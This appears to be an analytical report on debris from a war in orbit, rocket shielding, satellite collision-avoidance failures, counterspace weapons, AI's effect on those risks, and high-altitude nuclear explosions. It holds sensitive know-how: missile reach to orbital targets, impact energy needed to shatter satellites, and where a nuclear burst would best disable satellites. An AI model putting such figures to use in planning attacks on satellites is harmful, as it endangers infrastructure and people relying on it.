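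Forethought makes its scenario far worse in two more ways. It supposes that collisions grind all the debris into pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm, which gives 400 times as many dangerous pieces. It also multiplies the mass by 50 in case launches grow, which brings the total to 2.25 million tonnes. It then picks a danger 500,000 times today's from the wide range that results. Each launch would take 0.25 hits on average and have a 78% chance of getting through, so operators would need about 28% more launches for each success than without debris.

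The table corrects the mistake and shows how much depends on the other assumptions.

| Debris after the cascade | Danger compared with today | Hits per launch | Launches needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 tonnes, usual mix of sizes | 70 times | 0.00003 | 1.00003 |
| 2.25 million tonnes, usual mix of sizes | 3,500 times | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| 45,000 tonnes, all ground to under 1 cm | 28,000 times | 0.014 | 1.01 |
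| Forethought's chosen case | 500,000 times | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 2.25 million tonnes, all ground to under 1 cm | 1.4 million times | 0.7 | 2 |

Even in the worst row, half of all launches would succeed. The mass in that row, 2.25 million tonnes, is about 250 times everything now in low Earth orbit. ESA recorded about 3,700 tonnes of new hardware in orbit in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 600 years to launch that much. If the annual mass grew by 30% a year, the rate at which Forethought thinks launches are growing, it would take about 20 years.

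The assumption that all the debris is ground into small pieces is less plausible than the assumed mass, because drag would remove most small pieces faster than collisions could make them. Forethought recognises this and treats complete grinding as a worst case.

Some of the assumptions may understate the danger. Forethought bases its estimate on satellites, which survive many hits because so much of their surface is solar panel. A rocket's surface is mostly thin-walled tank, so a larger share of hits might be fatal. Forethought also warns that destroyed rockets would add to the debris. Rockets on a direct path into deep space would add little, because most of their fragments would continue outwards or fall back into the atmosphere.

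Satellites would be useless long before debris became dense enough to hit a departing rocket an average of 0.25 times per launch. At that density, a 10 m² satellite would take about four comparable hits a day.

### Shielding a rocket

Rockets carry little protection against debris today because they hardly need it. The standard debris shield for spacecraft is the Whipple shield, which the astronomer Fred Whipple proposed in the 1940s. It has a thin outer sheet some distance in front of the main wall. At 10 km/s, the pressure of an impact far exceeds the strength of any metal, so even a thin sheet makes a debris fragment shatter, melt or vaporise. The remains spread out as they cross the gap and hit the wall over a much larger area.

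In Forethought's example, a 1 cm fragment crosses a 20 cm gap and spreads into a circle with a radius of 10 cm. The circle's area is 400 times the fragment's cross-section. Forethought gives a factor of only 100 because it compares the circle's radius with the fragment's diameter.

A standard formula gives the thickness of aluminium wall, in centimetres, that will stop what remains:

t = 0.16 × d^(1/2) × (ρ₁ρ₂)^(1/6) × m^(1/3) × V × (70/Y)^(1/2) / S^(1/2)

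| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Diameter of the fragment | 1 cm |
| ρ₁ and ρ₂ | Densities of the fragment and the bumper | 2.7 g/cm³ each |
| m | Mass of the fragment | 2 g |
| V | Speed of a head-on impact | 10 km/s |
| S | Gap between the bumper and the wall | 20 cm |
| Y | Strength of the wall | 40,000 pounds per square inch, entered as 40 |

With a bumper in front of it, the wall would have to be 0.83 cm thick to withstand a 2 g fragment. Forethought gets 0.66 cm because it leaves out the mass term, a factor of 1.26 for a fragment of that mass. A solid aluminium ball of the same size weighs only 1.4 g and would require 0.74 cm. Without a bumper, the wall would have to be about 4.6 cm thick.

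Forethought applies these thicknesses to the whole 600 m² surface of a Falcon 9 rocket, whose two stages weigh about 30 tonnes empty. A single thick wall would weigh about 75 tonnes. An 8.3 mm wall with a 2.5 mm bumper in front of it would weigh about 17 tonnes, 13 for the wall and 4 for the bumper. But the first stage, which has most of the surface, drops away well below the debris and needs no shield. The tank walls are already about 5 mm thick, so the upper stage would need only about 3 mm more metal behind its bumper.

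Each tonne of shielding on an upper stage would still take the place of a tonne of payload. This is less of a burden for larger rockets, because their surface area grows more slowly than their volume. Starship's upper stage has about 1,400 m² of side surface, so an aluminium bumper and wall of the same thicknesses would weigh about 40 tonnes, even if the stage's existing skin provided no protection. Forethought puts Starship's payload at 100 to 150 tonnes. The bumper would also have to withstand the rush of air during the climb, which space station shields never face.

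A shield that stopped everything up to 1 cm would prevent about 98% of the dangerous hits from the war's debris, cutting the chance of a fatal hit from at most one in 2,800 to about one in 145,000. In Forethought's extreme cascade, the same shield would stop nearly all the debris, because no piece is larger than 1 cm. According to a single-wall formula that Forethought also uses, 4 mm of aluminium can stop a 1 mm aluminium grain at 10 km/s, so an ordinary tank wall could already stop the smallest grains in this range, but not those much over 1 mm.

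The International Space Station has tested shields of this kind for decades. Forethought estimates that the station presents about 2,000 m² to debris and that people have lived on it for some 24 years. Its exposure equals about 30 million crossings by a 100 m² rocket. Forethought guesses that debris is 10 to 100 times sparser at the station's altitude than where most satellites fly, which reduces the equivalent to between 300,000 and 3 million crossings. No impact has come close to destroying the station in those years. But most of its area is solar panel, and astronauts can repair minor damage, so a rocket might fare worse.

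### Crews and spacecraft that wait in orbit

A cargo company could accept losing one rocket in five and launch more, but nobody would accept those odds for a crew. NASA asked the companies that fly its astronauts to the space station to keep the chance of losing a crew below about one in 270 per mission. The war's debris would add a risk of at most one in 2,800 per crossing, so crews could still leave. If everything in low Earth orbit had shattered, fragments over 1 mm would pose a risk of up to one in 50 without shielding, which is far too high. A shield that stopped everything up to 1 cm would reduce the risk to about one in 2,600.

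Crews that return to Earth cross the debris twice, but their capsule is a smaller target than the whole rocket. A capsule 4 m wide presents about 13 m² from the front, so it would take about an eighth as many hits as the 100 m² rocket in the same time. Sharma and Baskar note that designers of crewed craft have to combine shielding with life support, backup systems and active monitoring, while designers of satellites mainly protect the electronics and keep the weight down.

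Waiting in low Earth orbit is far more dangerous than passing through it. SpaceX designed Starship to refuel in orbit from several tanker flights before going on to the Moon or Mars. A ship with a cross-section of 450 m² that waited for 30 days would have about 23,000 times the exposure to debris of a 100 m² rocket making a single crossing. If the war's debris had spread evenly through low Earth orbit, the ship would have about a 7% chance of being hit by a fragment larger than 1 cm. If it waited at an altitude near 550 km just after the war, the chance would be almost 50%.

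The ship could avoid much of this danger by refuelling at about 300 km, where drag clears small fragments within days. SpaceX already releases new Starlinks at about that height, partly because few other spacecraft operate there. The tankers would then stay below most of the debris, and only the fuelled ship would have to cross it. Spacecraft that spiral outwards on weak electric thrusters take weeks or months to climb through low Earth orbit, so after a severe cascade they would need a conventional rocket to carry them past the debris first.

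## Assessing a war in orbit and what AI adds to it

The imagined war would badly hurt satellite operators, but rockets could still cross the debris. It would require shattering 220 satellites and derelicts, whereas missiles launched from Earth have destroyed only five satellites since the space age began. Satellites could also collide without any shooting if operators lost the ability to steer them. AI could increase or reduce either danger.

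### Who has the weapons

Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey covers 13 countries developing ways to disrupt or destroy satellites. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Their arsenals include jammers, lasers and direct-ascent missiles.

Such missiles can reach orbital altitudes fairly easily. The Federation of American Scientists gives a rule of thumb that a missile fired straight up can lift its payload to about half its maximum range. A missile with a range of 1,100 km could therefore reach the satellites at 550 km in the worked case, and one with a range of 1,700 km could reach the derelicts at 850 km. Hitting these targets is harder, because the attacker also needs a precise homing vehicle and good measurements of the target's orbit.

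On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". This was the first time the country had acknowledged having them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink gave no details, but Marcia Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026) reports that Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation suggested on X that he might mean jammers, which make no debris.

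In late October, China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit that it had launched several months earlier. Reuters broke the story, citing four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon then confirmed that it knew of the test (Cook, 2026, *How China's space weapons could threaten America*). One source said the device was part of a system that could attack a satellite with a missile or projectile. Two said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). Sources told ABC News that the test was China's first of its kind and probably not explosive (*China tested space weapon in October*, 2026).

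Neither country broke the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 by putting such weapons in orbit, because the treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there.

Trevithick and Altman describe spacecraft that could attack a satellite by ramming it, shooting at it, grabbing it with a robotic arm, spraying its lenses or jamming its signals. Some of these methods have precedents. The Soviet Union fired a cannon in orbit in the 1970s, the United States accused Russia of firing a projectile into empty space in 2020, and China used one satellite to move another in 2022.

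Most of these methods would make little debris. A craft in the same orbit as its target approaches slowly, but a 100 kg craft would have to hit a 600 kg satellite at about 700 m/s to deliver the 40 joules per gram that shatter it. To destroy the whole satellite, an attacker would have to fire something fast or approach from a different orbit.

### Interceptors based in space

The United States is also developing interceptors that would wait in orbit and strike ballistic missiles in flight, as part of its planned Golden Dome missile-defence system. Meink said in September that the interceptors had gone from a first contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) found that the government had awarded at least one prototype contract but had told the public little about the system.

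Missile-defence interceptors based in orbit could make a large exchange easier to start. An interceptor in low orbit passes over any given launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so keeping some always within reach requires a great many. Like interceptors on the ground, they could probably also hit satellites, so a full system could put hundreds of anti-satellite weapons in orbit, whatever its owner intended.

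A rival might also want to shoot down the interceptors before launching its own missiles, which would make the interceptors some of the first targets in a major war. This is conjecture, since no such system is in service and its final size and altitude are not public. If the interceptors flew well below 500 km, most of the debris from such an attack would fall out of orbit within months or a few years.

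### Jamming, dazzling and hacking

States at war have so far attacked satellite services with methods that don't break satellites into pieces. A jammer drowns out a satellite's signals with radio noise, and a spoofer sends false signals that receivers mistake for real ones. A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera. The effects of jamming and dazzling usually end when the attacker stops, and those of a cyberattack can also be reversible. However, a satellite that loses control because of such an attack may later collide with something.

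Samson and Brett report 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. The operations came from both sides and targeted 72 organisations. During protests in January 2026, Iran spoofed Starlink terminals and briefly cut users off from the internet. Ukraine worked with SpaceX to stop Russian troops from using Starlink. Because of such cases, CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) asks whether armies will increasingly regard commercial satellites as legitimate targets.

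*Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) argues that the debris physical attacks would create strongly deters states from launching them, so hacking may become the main way to fight in orbit. The record so far fits that prediction. But the same work describes a cascade as a minefield that no rocket could safely cross, which is far more pessimistic than estimates of a rocket's exposure to debris.

### Why a state might hold back

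Debris from an attack also endangers the attacker. In the worked case, fragments over 1 cm would hit a 10 m² satellite at 550 km about 0.07 times on average in the first year, so a state with 1,000 such satellites there would lose about 70. Smith quotes Samson's warning that the United States "stands to lose the most" from a conflict in space because it depends on satellites the most. She worried that China and Russia would use Meink's announcement to justify their own weapons.

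Self-interest is not a reliable restraint, though. Russia's 2021 test endangered the space station while Russian cosmonauts were on board. A state with only ten satellites at 550 km would have about an even chance of losing none in the first year, so it would have less reason to hold back. North Korea is one of the 13 countries in the survey, but only the four countries that have destroyed satellites have shown they can hit one.

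Satellites are hard to protect, so a state that expects an attack also has a reason to strike first instead of holding back, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight the First Space War*. It can also be hard to tell whether a craft that can inspect or refuel satellites is a weapon.

A war on the ground could give a country a motive to attack satellites. In March 2026, an Iranian missile attack wounded 12 American service members at a base in Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association, CNN later reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before the attack. In September, the head of the US Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said that its orbital weapons could defend troops against "space-enabled attacks". The Association interprets this as a hint that the United States might disable other countries' satellites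 when they support military operations. In a case like the Iranian attack, those satellites would belong to a nuclear power that was not openly in the war.

### A simulated war

In 2023, Anelí Bongers and José Torres, economists at the University of Málaga, published a simulation of a war in space. According to SpaceWar, weapons in their scenario destroy 250 satellites and create 25.5 million fragments over 1 cm. That is 102,000 fragments per satellite, the same figure they give in Universe Today's *If There Were a War in Space* for anti-satellite tests.

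Their total of 25.5 million fragments is three times the worked case's 8.5 million, although their war destroys only 30 more objects. They assume 102,000 fragments per satellite, which is what NASA's formula gives for a satellite of about 2.8 tonnes. That would be high for most modern satellites if the formula were right. But the Chinese test of 2007 and the DebriSat experiment both produced over three times as many fragments as the formula predicts, so 25.5 million is plausible for a war of this size.

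The researchers conclude that near-Earth orbit would become "completely useless for any human activity". According to Universe Today, the debris would wipe out every surviving satellite in roughly 40 years. That is about right only if the debris never falls, in which case 25.5 million fragments spread evenly through low Earth orbit would hit about nine in ten satellites of 10 m² within 40 years. But most fragments over 1 cm would fall from 550 km within a year or two, and operators would replace many of the satellites they lost. The effects would last much longer at higher altitudes, and Bongers and Torres blame high-altitude tests for damage that takes 1,000 years to disappear.

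More detailed simulations have covered only single attacks. *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (Thiele and Boley, 2021) followed each simulated fragment until it fell or ten years had passed. For a test like India's, NASA's break-up model produced 1,168 pieces over 10 cm, far more than trackers catalogued from the actual test. The paper's preliminary analysis of the Russian test used the roughly 5,700 satellites in low orbit at the time, less than half the number there by the end of 2025.

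### What the worked case would require

The worked case would require 44 times as many successful strikes as direct-ascent missiles have ever achieved. Attacking the two groups of targets would also require different motives.

Shooting down the 200 satellites at 550 km would be a poor use of missiles if they belonged to a large constellation. They would amount to about 2% of Starlink, and the network would keep working without them. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) calls such constellations "virtually immune" to direct-ascent attack for this reason. A state fighting a rival that has a constellation would gain more by jamming or hacking it. If jamming and hacking failed, the state might consider weapons that affect a whole region of orbit at once, such as a nuclear explosion or a cloud of pellets. Large spy satellites are more tempting targets for missiles,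 but there are far fewer of them.

The 20 derelicts at 850 km have no military value, so an attacker would destroy them only by mistake or to create debris. Some military satellites operate near that height, so a war could break up large objects there, but 20 would be a lot. The derelicts matter most for the distant future because they would produce almost all the debris left after the first decade. An actual war would probably leave less long-lived debris than the worked case, unless someone deliberately created it.

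### What would happen if satellites stopped steering

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) proposes the CRASH Clock as a measure of how much satellites in low orbit depend on steering to avoid collisions. It is the expected time until two tracked objects would come close enough for a possible collision if all manoeuvres stopped and satellites could no longer control which way they point.

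They divide low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and use the public catalogue to find how many satellites, rocket stages and pieces of debris each shell holds. The rate of possible collisions in a shell is:

Γ = v × V × Σ (f × n₁ × n₂ × A)

The Clock is 1 divided by the total of these rates for all shells. The average relative speed, v, is 4/3 of the orbital speed, or about 10 km/s at an altitude of 550 km. V is the volume of the shell, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of two kinds of object per unit volume. The sum covers every pairing of kinds. The factor f is 1 when the two objects are of different kinds and ½ when they are of the same kind, so that no pair counts twice.

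A is the area of a circle whose radius is the largest miss distance that counts as a possible collision. Thiele and colleagues chose 10 m when both objects are satellites or rocket stages, which makes A about 300 m². They chose 5 m when one object is debris and 10 cm when both are. In June 2025, a band 30 km thick around an altitude of 550 km held about one satellite per 5 million cubic kilometres. The formula gives one possible collision every 11 days in that band.

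The values below come from the paper and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026), the web page where the researchers update the figure. If the Clock is at τ days, the chance of at least one possible collision within t days is 1 − e^(−t/τ).

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
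| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| March 2026 | 3 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The Clock has fallen mainly because companies have launched so many satellites. The number of possible collisions between satellites rises with the square of their density, and since about 2020 it has exceeded the number of possible collisions between satellites and debris.

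The Clock's value depends heavily on the miss distance that counts as a collision. Thiele and colleagues defend 10 m by pointing out that recent Starlink satellites are about 29 m long with their solar panels and would tumble if nobody controlled them. Two thin rods of that length typically touch if their centres pass within about 9 m. But if only the solar panels touched, the impact might not shatter either satellite. With a stricter limit of 4.8 m for two satellites, based on average satellite areas, the Clock stood at 701 days in 2018 and 23 days in June 2025. If the ratio between the two versions has not changed, the stricter one would have stood at about 10 days in May 2026.

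The formula also assumes that satellites are scattered at random, but constellations keep theirs carefully spaced. To check this assumption, Thiele and colleagues simulated objects in their actual June 2025 orbits, with no satellites steering. Two objects passed within 100 m of each other every 42 minutes on average, while the formula gives 60 minutes. In one run, a satellite passed within 30 m of a piece of debris in the first three hours.

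Thiele and colleagues warn that the Clock does not measure the start of a cascade or show that one is under way. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill rather than to a Hollywood disaster that ends all activity in orbit. Operators could carry on, but with a higher risk of damage.

### How a fleet could lose control

Solar storms have already disrupted collision avoidance. In May 2024, during the strongest geomagnetic storm in decades, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to offset the extra drag. Collision risks were very difficult to assess during the storm and afterwards because so many satellites moved at once and drag was so hard to predict. During such storms, estimates of a satellite's position can be wrong by several kilometres. The storm of 1859 was at least twice as strong and lasted several days. Software can also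 fail. In 2019, an ESA satellite had to dodge a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising risk of a collision.

None of these events stopped all steering, which is what the Clock assumes would happen. If an event stopped all steering for a week, the May 2026 value implies about three possible collisions, and the stricter version implies 0.7. By NASA's formula, a collision between two 575 kg Starlinks would make about 52,000 fragments over 1 cm. It would take about 120 such collisions to match the debris from the 200 satellites in the worked case.

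At one collision every 2.5 days, that would take ten months. But a tumbling Starlink at 550 km falls out of orbit in about eight months at average solar activity, so the fleet would thin out before reaching that number. Even if every satellite stayed up for the full eight months, there would be about 100 possible collisions, or about 23 by the stricter count. Petersen and colleagues simulated a nuclear explosion that disables nearly all working satellites and got 26 collisions in ten years, which supports the lower figure. Gopalan and Honnappa note that SpaceX is also lowering many Starlinks to altitudes with less debris. Dead ones would fall out of orbit sooner from there.

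Loss of control could therefore cause a serious accident within days, but random collisions alone would probably produce less debris than the imagined war. A hostile intruder who could steer the satellites might do more damage than random collisions would. It is conjecture whether anyone could gain such control and keep it long enough to cause many collisions.

### AI and attacks on satellite operators

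AI agents can already find flaws in software and carry out much of an intrusion, which makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Satellite operators are exposed to these attacks because they control their fleets through computers on the ground. Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey documents major breaches of ESA's computer systems and reports that some geostationary communications satellites send data without encryption. It also discusses how attackers might reach satellites through flaws in open-source software.

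There is less evidence that AI has made attacks on satellites themselves more dangerous. The count of 161 operations ends in March 2025, before today's most capable agents existed. Samson and Brett do not attribute any of the operations to AI or describe any that made satellites collide. Breaking into an office network is much easier than taking over a spacecraft's engines.

AI could lead more people with little understanding of satellites to attack them. In 2022, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that had agreed to supply Ukraine with radar images. The address it gave out belonged to an ESA website. It is unclear whether the group intended this, but amateurs can hit a bystander this way by mistake. Tools that make attacks easier would probably make such mistakes more common.

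A successful attack on one operator could matter a great deal, because SpaceX owns so many satellites. Thiele and colleagues put the chance of a possible collision within a day at 17%, and the chance of one involving a Starlink satellite at 15%. Nearly all of the risk that the Clock measures would therefore arise if SpaceX alone lost control of its fleet.

### Autonomous spacecraft and faster decisions

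Close approaches between rival satellites are well documented. American surveillance satellites have approached three Chinese ones in high orbit. In March 2025, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force described Chinese satellites in low orbit as "practicing dogfighting". Published accounts do not indicate that AI flew any of these craft. AI could let a small team control many satellites at once and keep them working when jamming cuts their links to the ground. It could also let the satellites act on a false alarm before a person could step in, though both possibilities are conjecture.

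Any attack would leave little time to decide on a response, since a direct-ascent missile can reach a satellite at 550 km within about seven minutes of launch. If both sides used AI to detect attacks and recommend a response, each might feel pressed to act first. An AI system might also mistake an accident for an attack, since an untracked fragment can disable a satellite without warning or obvious cause.

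AI is not known to have caused such an escalation in space. But a mistake would be especially dangerous if it involved the satellites that detect missile launches or check compliance with arms treaties. Forethought argues that losing these satellites could destabilise relations between nuclear powers by making a first strike more appealing. Such a loss could involve very little debris, so limiting debris would not by itself prevent the worst consequences of a conflict in orbit.

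### Automated steering as protection and as a weakness

Automated collision avoidance is the best documented of these cases. Starlink satellites plan their own avoidance manoeuvres without human involvement. SpaceX reported 207,152 manoeuvres for the six months to May 2026, or one every 76 seconds, which is far too many for people to plan one by one. Thiele and colleagues think active management seems to be the only reason there has been no major collision between satellites recently.

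Automated steering does not have to involve modern AI, since fixed rules can also decide when a satellite should move. But it can fail in ways that more capable systems could share. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) traced chains of manoeuvres through Starlink. In June 2023, a small research satellite, TROPICS-07, came so close to a Starlink satellite that the collision risk exceeded SpaceX's limit at the time. The Starlink satellite moved aside, which brought it too close to its neighbour, so the neighbour moved too. The chain continued for 22 steps before the satellites were safely apart. In another case, one fragment of Cosmos 1408 led to 27 extra manoeuvres within the fleet.

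None of these chains caused a collision, and each satellite worked as intended. But the chains show that one satellite's avoidance manoeuvre can create work for many others. After a large break-up, thousands of fragments could start such chains at the same time. Gopalan and Honnappa point out that satellites have limited computing power on board, and that thousands of new fragments are hard to catalogue in real time. Collision avoidance could then become overloaded, as it does in their model.

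Shared software adds another danger. If 10,000 satellites run the same program, a single faulty update or bad set of tracking data could affect all of them. Separate failures are much easier to survive, because working satellites can avoid the failed ones. An operator can limit the danger by updating satellites in small batches and keeping a simpler backup system that does not depend on the same data.

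AI also adds to the crowding in orbit. Eco-Business' *Race to deploy AI data centres in space raises safety concerns* (2026) reports companies' plans for large constellations of AI data centres, along with warnings about collisions. If today's crowded shells held ten times as many satellites, the time to a possible collision if satellites could not steer would fall a hundredfold, from 2.5 days to 36 minutes. The real change would be smaller because the new constellations would also use other altitudes, but people would still have much less time to recover from a failure.

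### The case that AI lowers the risk

AI could also make both accidents and war in orbit less likely. Better predictions of drag and orbits would reduce false alarms, which now cause many needless manoeuvres. SpaceX already shares the results of its collision checks with other operators for free, using a satellite-based tracking system called Stargaze. AI could help smaller operators act on such warnings. Many of them currently don't publish their planned manoeuvres.

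Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. An operator can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software before anyone exploits them, and to test how its fleet would respond to a storm or a failed update. If AI could judge in seconds instead of minutes whether a satellite had failed or come under attack, commanders could also have more of the seven minutes left to make their decision. They would lose that benefit if governments automated the decision as well.

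AI could even reduce the amount of debris in a war. If it makes hacking and jamming more effective, a state has less reason to shoot at satellites. Automated steering also makes large constellations possible, which gives a state less reason to shoot because one missile does little damage to the whole.

Whether AI makes orbit safer overall depends mostly on whether its failures affect satellites separately or all at once. Automated steering already prevents many ordinary collisions, and there is no record of AI causing harm in orbit on a comparable scale. The danger is a rare failure that affects a whole fleet, and years of safe operation are weak evidence of how likely that is.

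## Assessing a nuclear explosion in orbit

The imagined war requires 220 separate hits, but a single nuclear explosion could disable thousands of satellites with radiation while breaking up very few. Most of the debris would come later, as the dead satellites collided with one another.

### X-rays, the electromagnetic pulse and trapped electrons

A few hundred kilometres up, there is too little air to carry a blast wave. A weapon that explodes there can release 70 to 80% of its energy as X-rays, according to Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The energy that reaches each square metre at a distance R is:

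Φ = 0.7 × Y / (4πR²)

Here Y is the energy of the explosion, about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules for one megaton. Petersen and colleagues assume that 40 joules per square metre permanently disables a satellite, so the limit is 2,400 km for one megaton. But the Earth shields most satellites from the explosion. In their main case, one megaton at 500 km above the South Atlantic, X-rays disable 383 of about 13,300 satellites, or 2.9%.

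Very few satellites would break apart. A collision shatters a satellite when it delivers 40 joules per gram. A compact satellite would have to be within about 8 km of the explosion to absorb that much energy, and a recent Starlink within about 24 km. These distances are rough because heat does not break things the way an impact does. Unless the attacker aimed at a satellite, the chance of one being within 24 km would be about 1% at the density of satellites near 550 km altitude in June 2025.

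The electromagnetic pulse mainly affects the ground. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of the air 20 to 40 km up, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths so that together they give off a powerful burst of radio energy. The pulse can be devastating over an area as large as the continental United States, according to *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016). It could damage the ground stations that control satellites. The explosion's altitude determines whether the pulse or the direct damage to satellites is worse. An explosion at 30 km makes an appreciable pulse but barely harms satellites, according to CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*.

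The weapon's radioactive debris is the greatest danger to satellites because it gives off fast electrons as it decays. Each electron spirals around a line of the Earth's magnetic field, bounces back and forth between the hemispheres and slowly drifts around the planet. The electrons form an artificial radiation belt, which satellites cross many times a day. The radiation gradually ruins the satellites' transistors and solar cells.

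The belt depends heavily on where the weapon explodes. The magnetic field is unusually weak over the South Atlantic, so drifting electrons dip lower there. Electrons from an explosion near the magnetic equator over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia would hit the atmosphere when they reached the South Atlantic, and no lasting belt would form. An explosion over the South Atlantic can pack electrons into a small volume that overlaps the busiest orbits.

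### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. At the time, 24 satellites were in orbit or about to launch. According to Conrad and colleagues, the test damaged at least eight of them.

Two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, lost about 22% of their solar power and stopped transmitting 24 and 36 days after the explosion. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, launched a day after the test. One of its command decoders began to fail about a month later, and the whole command system failed in February 1963. Engineers traced the fault to transistors damaged by high-energy electrons. The Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton weapons at high altitude in October and November 1962, so those tests may have caused some of the later damage.

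The artificial belts from most tests faded within about a month. Electrons from Starfish Prime persisted for several years.

### How many satellites would fail today

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *High Altitude Nuclear Detonations (HAND) Against Low Earth Orbit Satellites ("HALEOS")* (2001) concluded that one explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons, about the size of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, could within weeks to months disable every satellite in low orbit that lacks special protection. The table compares some of the report's results with later ones.

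| Source | Explosion | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 10 kilotons at 150 km | Satellites near 800 km in 2 to 4 months |
| Conrad and colleagues | 20 kilotons at 200 km | A weather satellite in 30 days, the space station in 100 |
| Conrad and colleagues | 5 megatons at 200 km | Both within about 2 hours |
| Petersen and colleagues | 10 kilotons at 500 km | 92% of satellites in a year, or 19% if they tolerate three times the radiation |
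| Petersen and colleagues | 100 kilotons at 500 km | 90% in a month, or in three months with the higher tolerance |
| Petersen and colleagues | 1 megaton at 500 km | 98% in a week, or 97% in 15 days with the higher tolerance |

The results for small weapons differ partly because the studies assume that satellites can withstand different amounts of radiation. The agency assumed 7,000 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) for satellites near 800 km. Petersen and colleagues assume 40,000 or 120,000. In the strongest part of their one-megaton belt, electronics behind 2 mm of aluminium would absorb 40,000 rads in 22 minutes. Satellites spend only a small part of each orbit there, so it takes 1.9 days for half of them to fail.

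The strength of the belt is much less certain. Conrad and colleagues put the error in such predictions at a factor of 10 to 100 or more. In past tests, the share of electrons that stayed trapped ranged from one in ten million to nearly a tenth. In the main case of Petersen and colleagues, about a tenth of all the electrons that the debris would eventually give off are trapped, which is at the top of that range. If their predicted belt from a one-megaton explosion were ten times too strong, the result would resemble the 100-kiloton case, and most satellites would still fail within a few months. If it were a hundred times too strong, most might survive the first year.

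Estimates of the immediate damage also differ. The research organisation RAND estimates that a 110-kiloton explosion could immediately jeopardise about 20% of satellites in low orbit, according to HSToday's *RAND*. Petersen and colleagues calculate that X-rays from 100 kilotons would disable only 0.3%. RAND may be counting temporary faults as well as permanent ones. An explosion at 400 km, one of the heights in RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025), would be in direct view of only about 13% of an evenly filled shell of satellites at 550 km. To reach 20%, it would therefore have to affect nearly every satellite in view, and probably occur near a crowded part of the sky.

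Satellites in higher orbits would mostly survive. Conrad and colleagues found that only explosions of about 10 megatons threatened navigation or geostationary satellites. Even then, a new GPS satellite would last seven years instead of ten, though older ones could fail much sooner.

### The allegation against Russia

In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space.

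American officials have linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up. Russia says the satellite tests equipment under strong radiation. Mallory Stewart, then a senior State Department official, replied in May 2024 that the radiation there was too weak for the tests Russia described. The United States has not said that Cosmos 2553 carries a nuclear weapon. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the satellite appeared to be tumbling and might no longer work.

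In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia argued that the text should cover all weapons in space.

The latest, more specific claim came on 23 November 2026, when three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Russia had reportedly stored it, fully built, near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days of the warnings, which dated from early November. In *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) points out that the wording in the reports varies between Russia "could" launch it and "apparently plans" to. The reports include no level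 of confidence, so readers can't tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was.

The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded", and German officials would not confirm them, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, said in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole) that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency says Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon that could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). The evidence that Russia is developing a weapon is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is about to launch one.

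### What the treaties forbid

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon and anywhere else in space. Russia would break the treaty by launching a nuclear-armed Sputnik-S into orbit, but not by building it and keeping it on the ground. The treaty gives other states no right to inspect a satellite in orbit, so they would find it hard to prove that one was armed.

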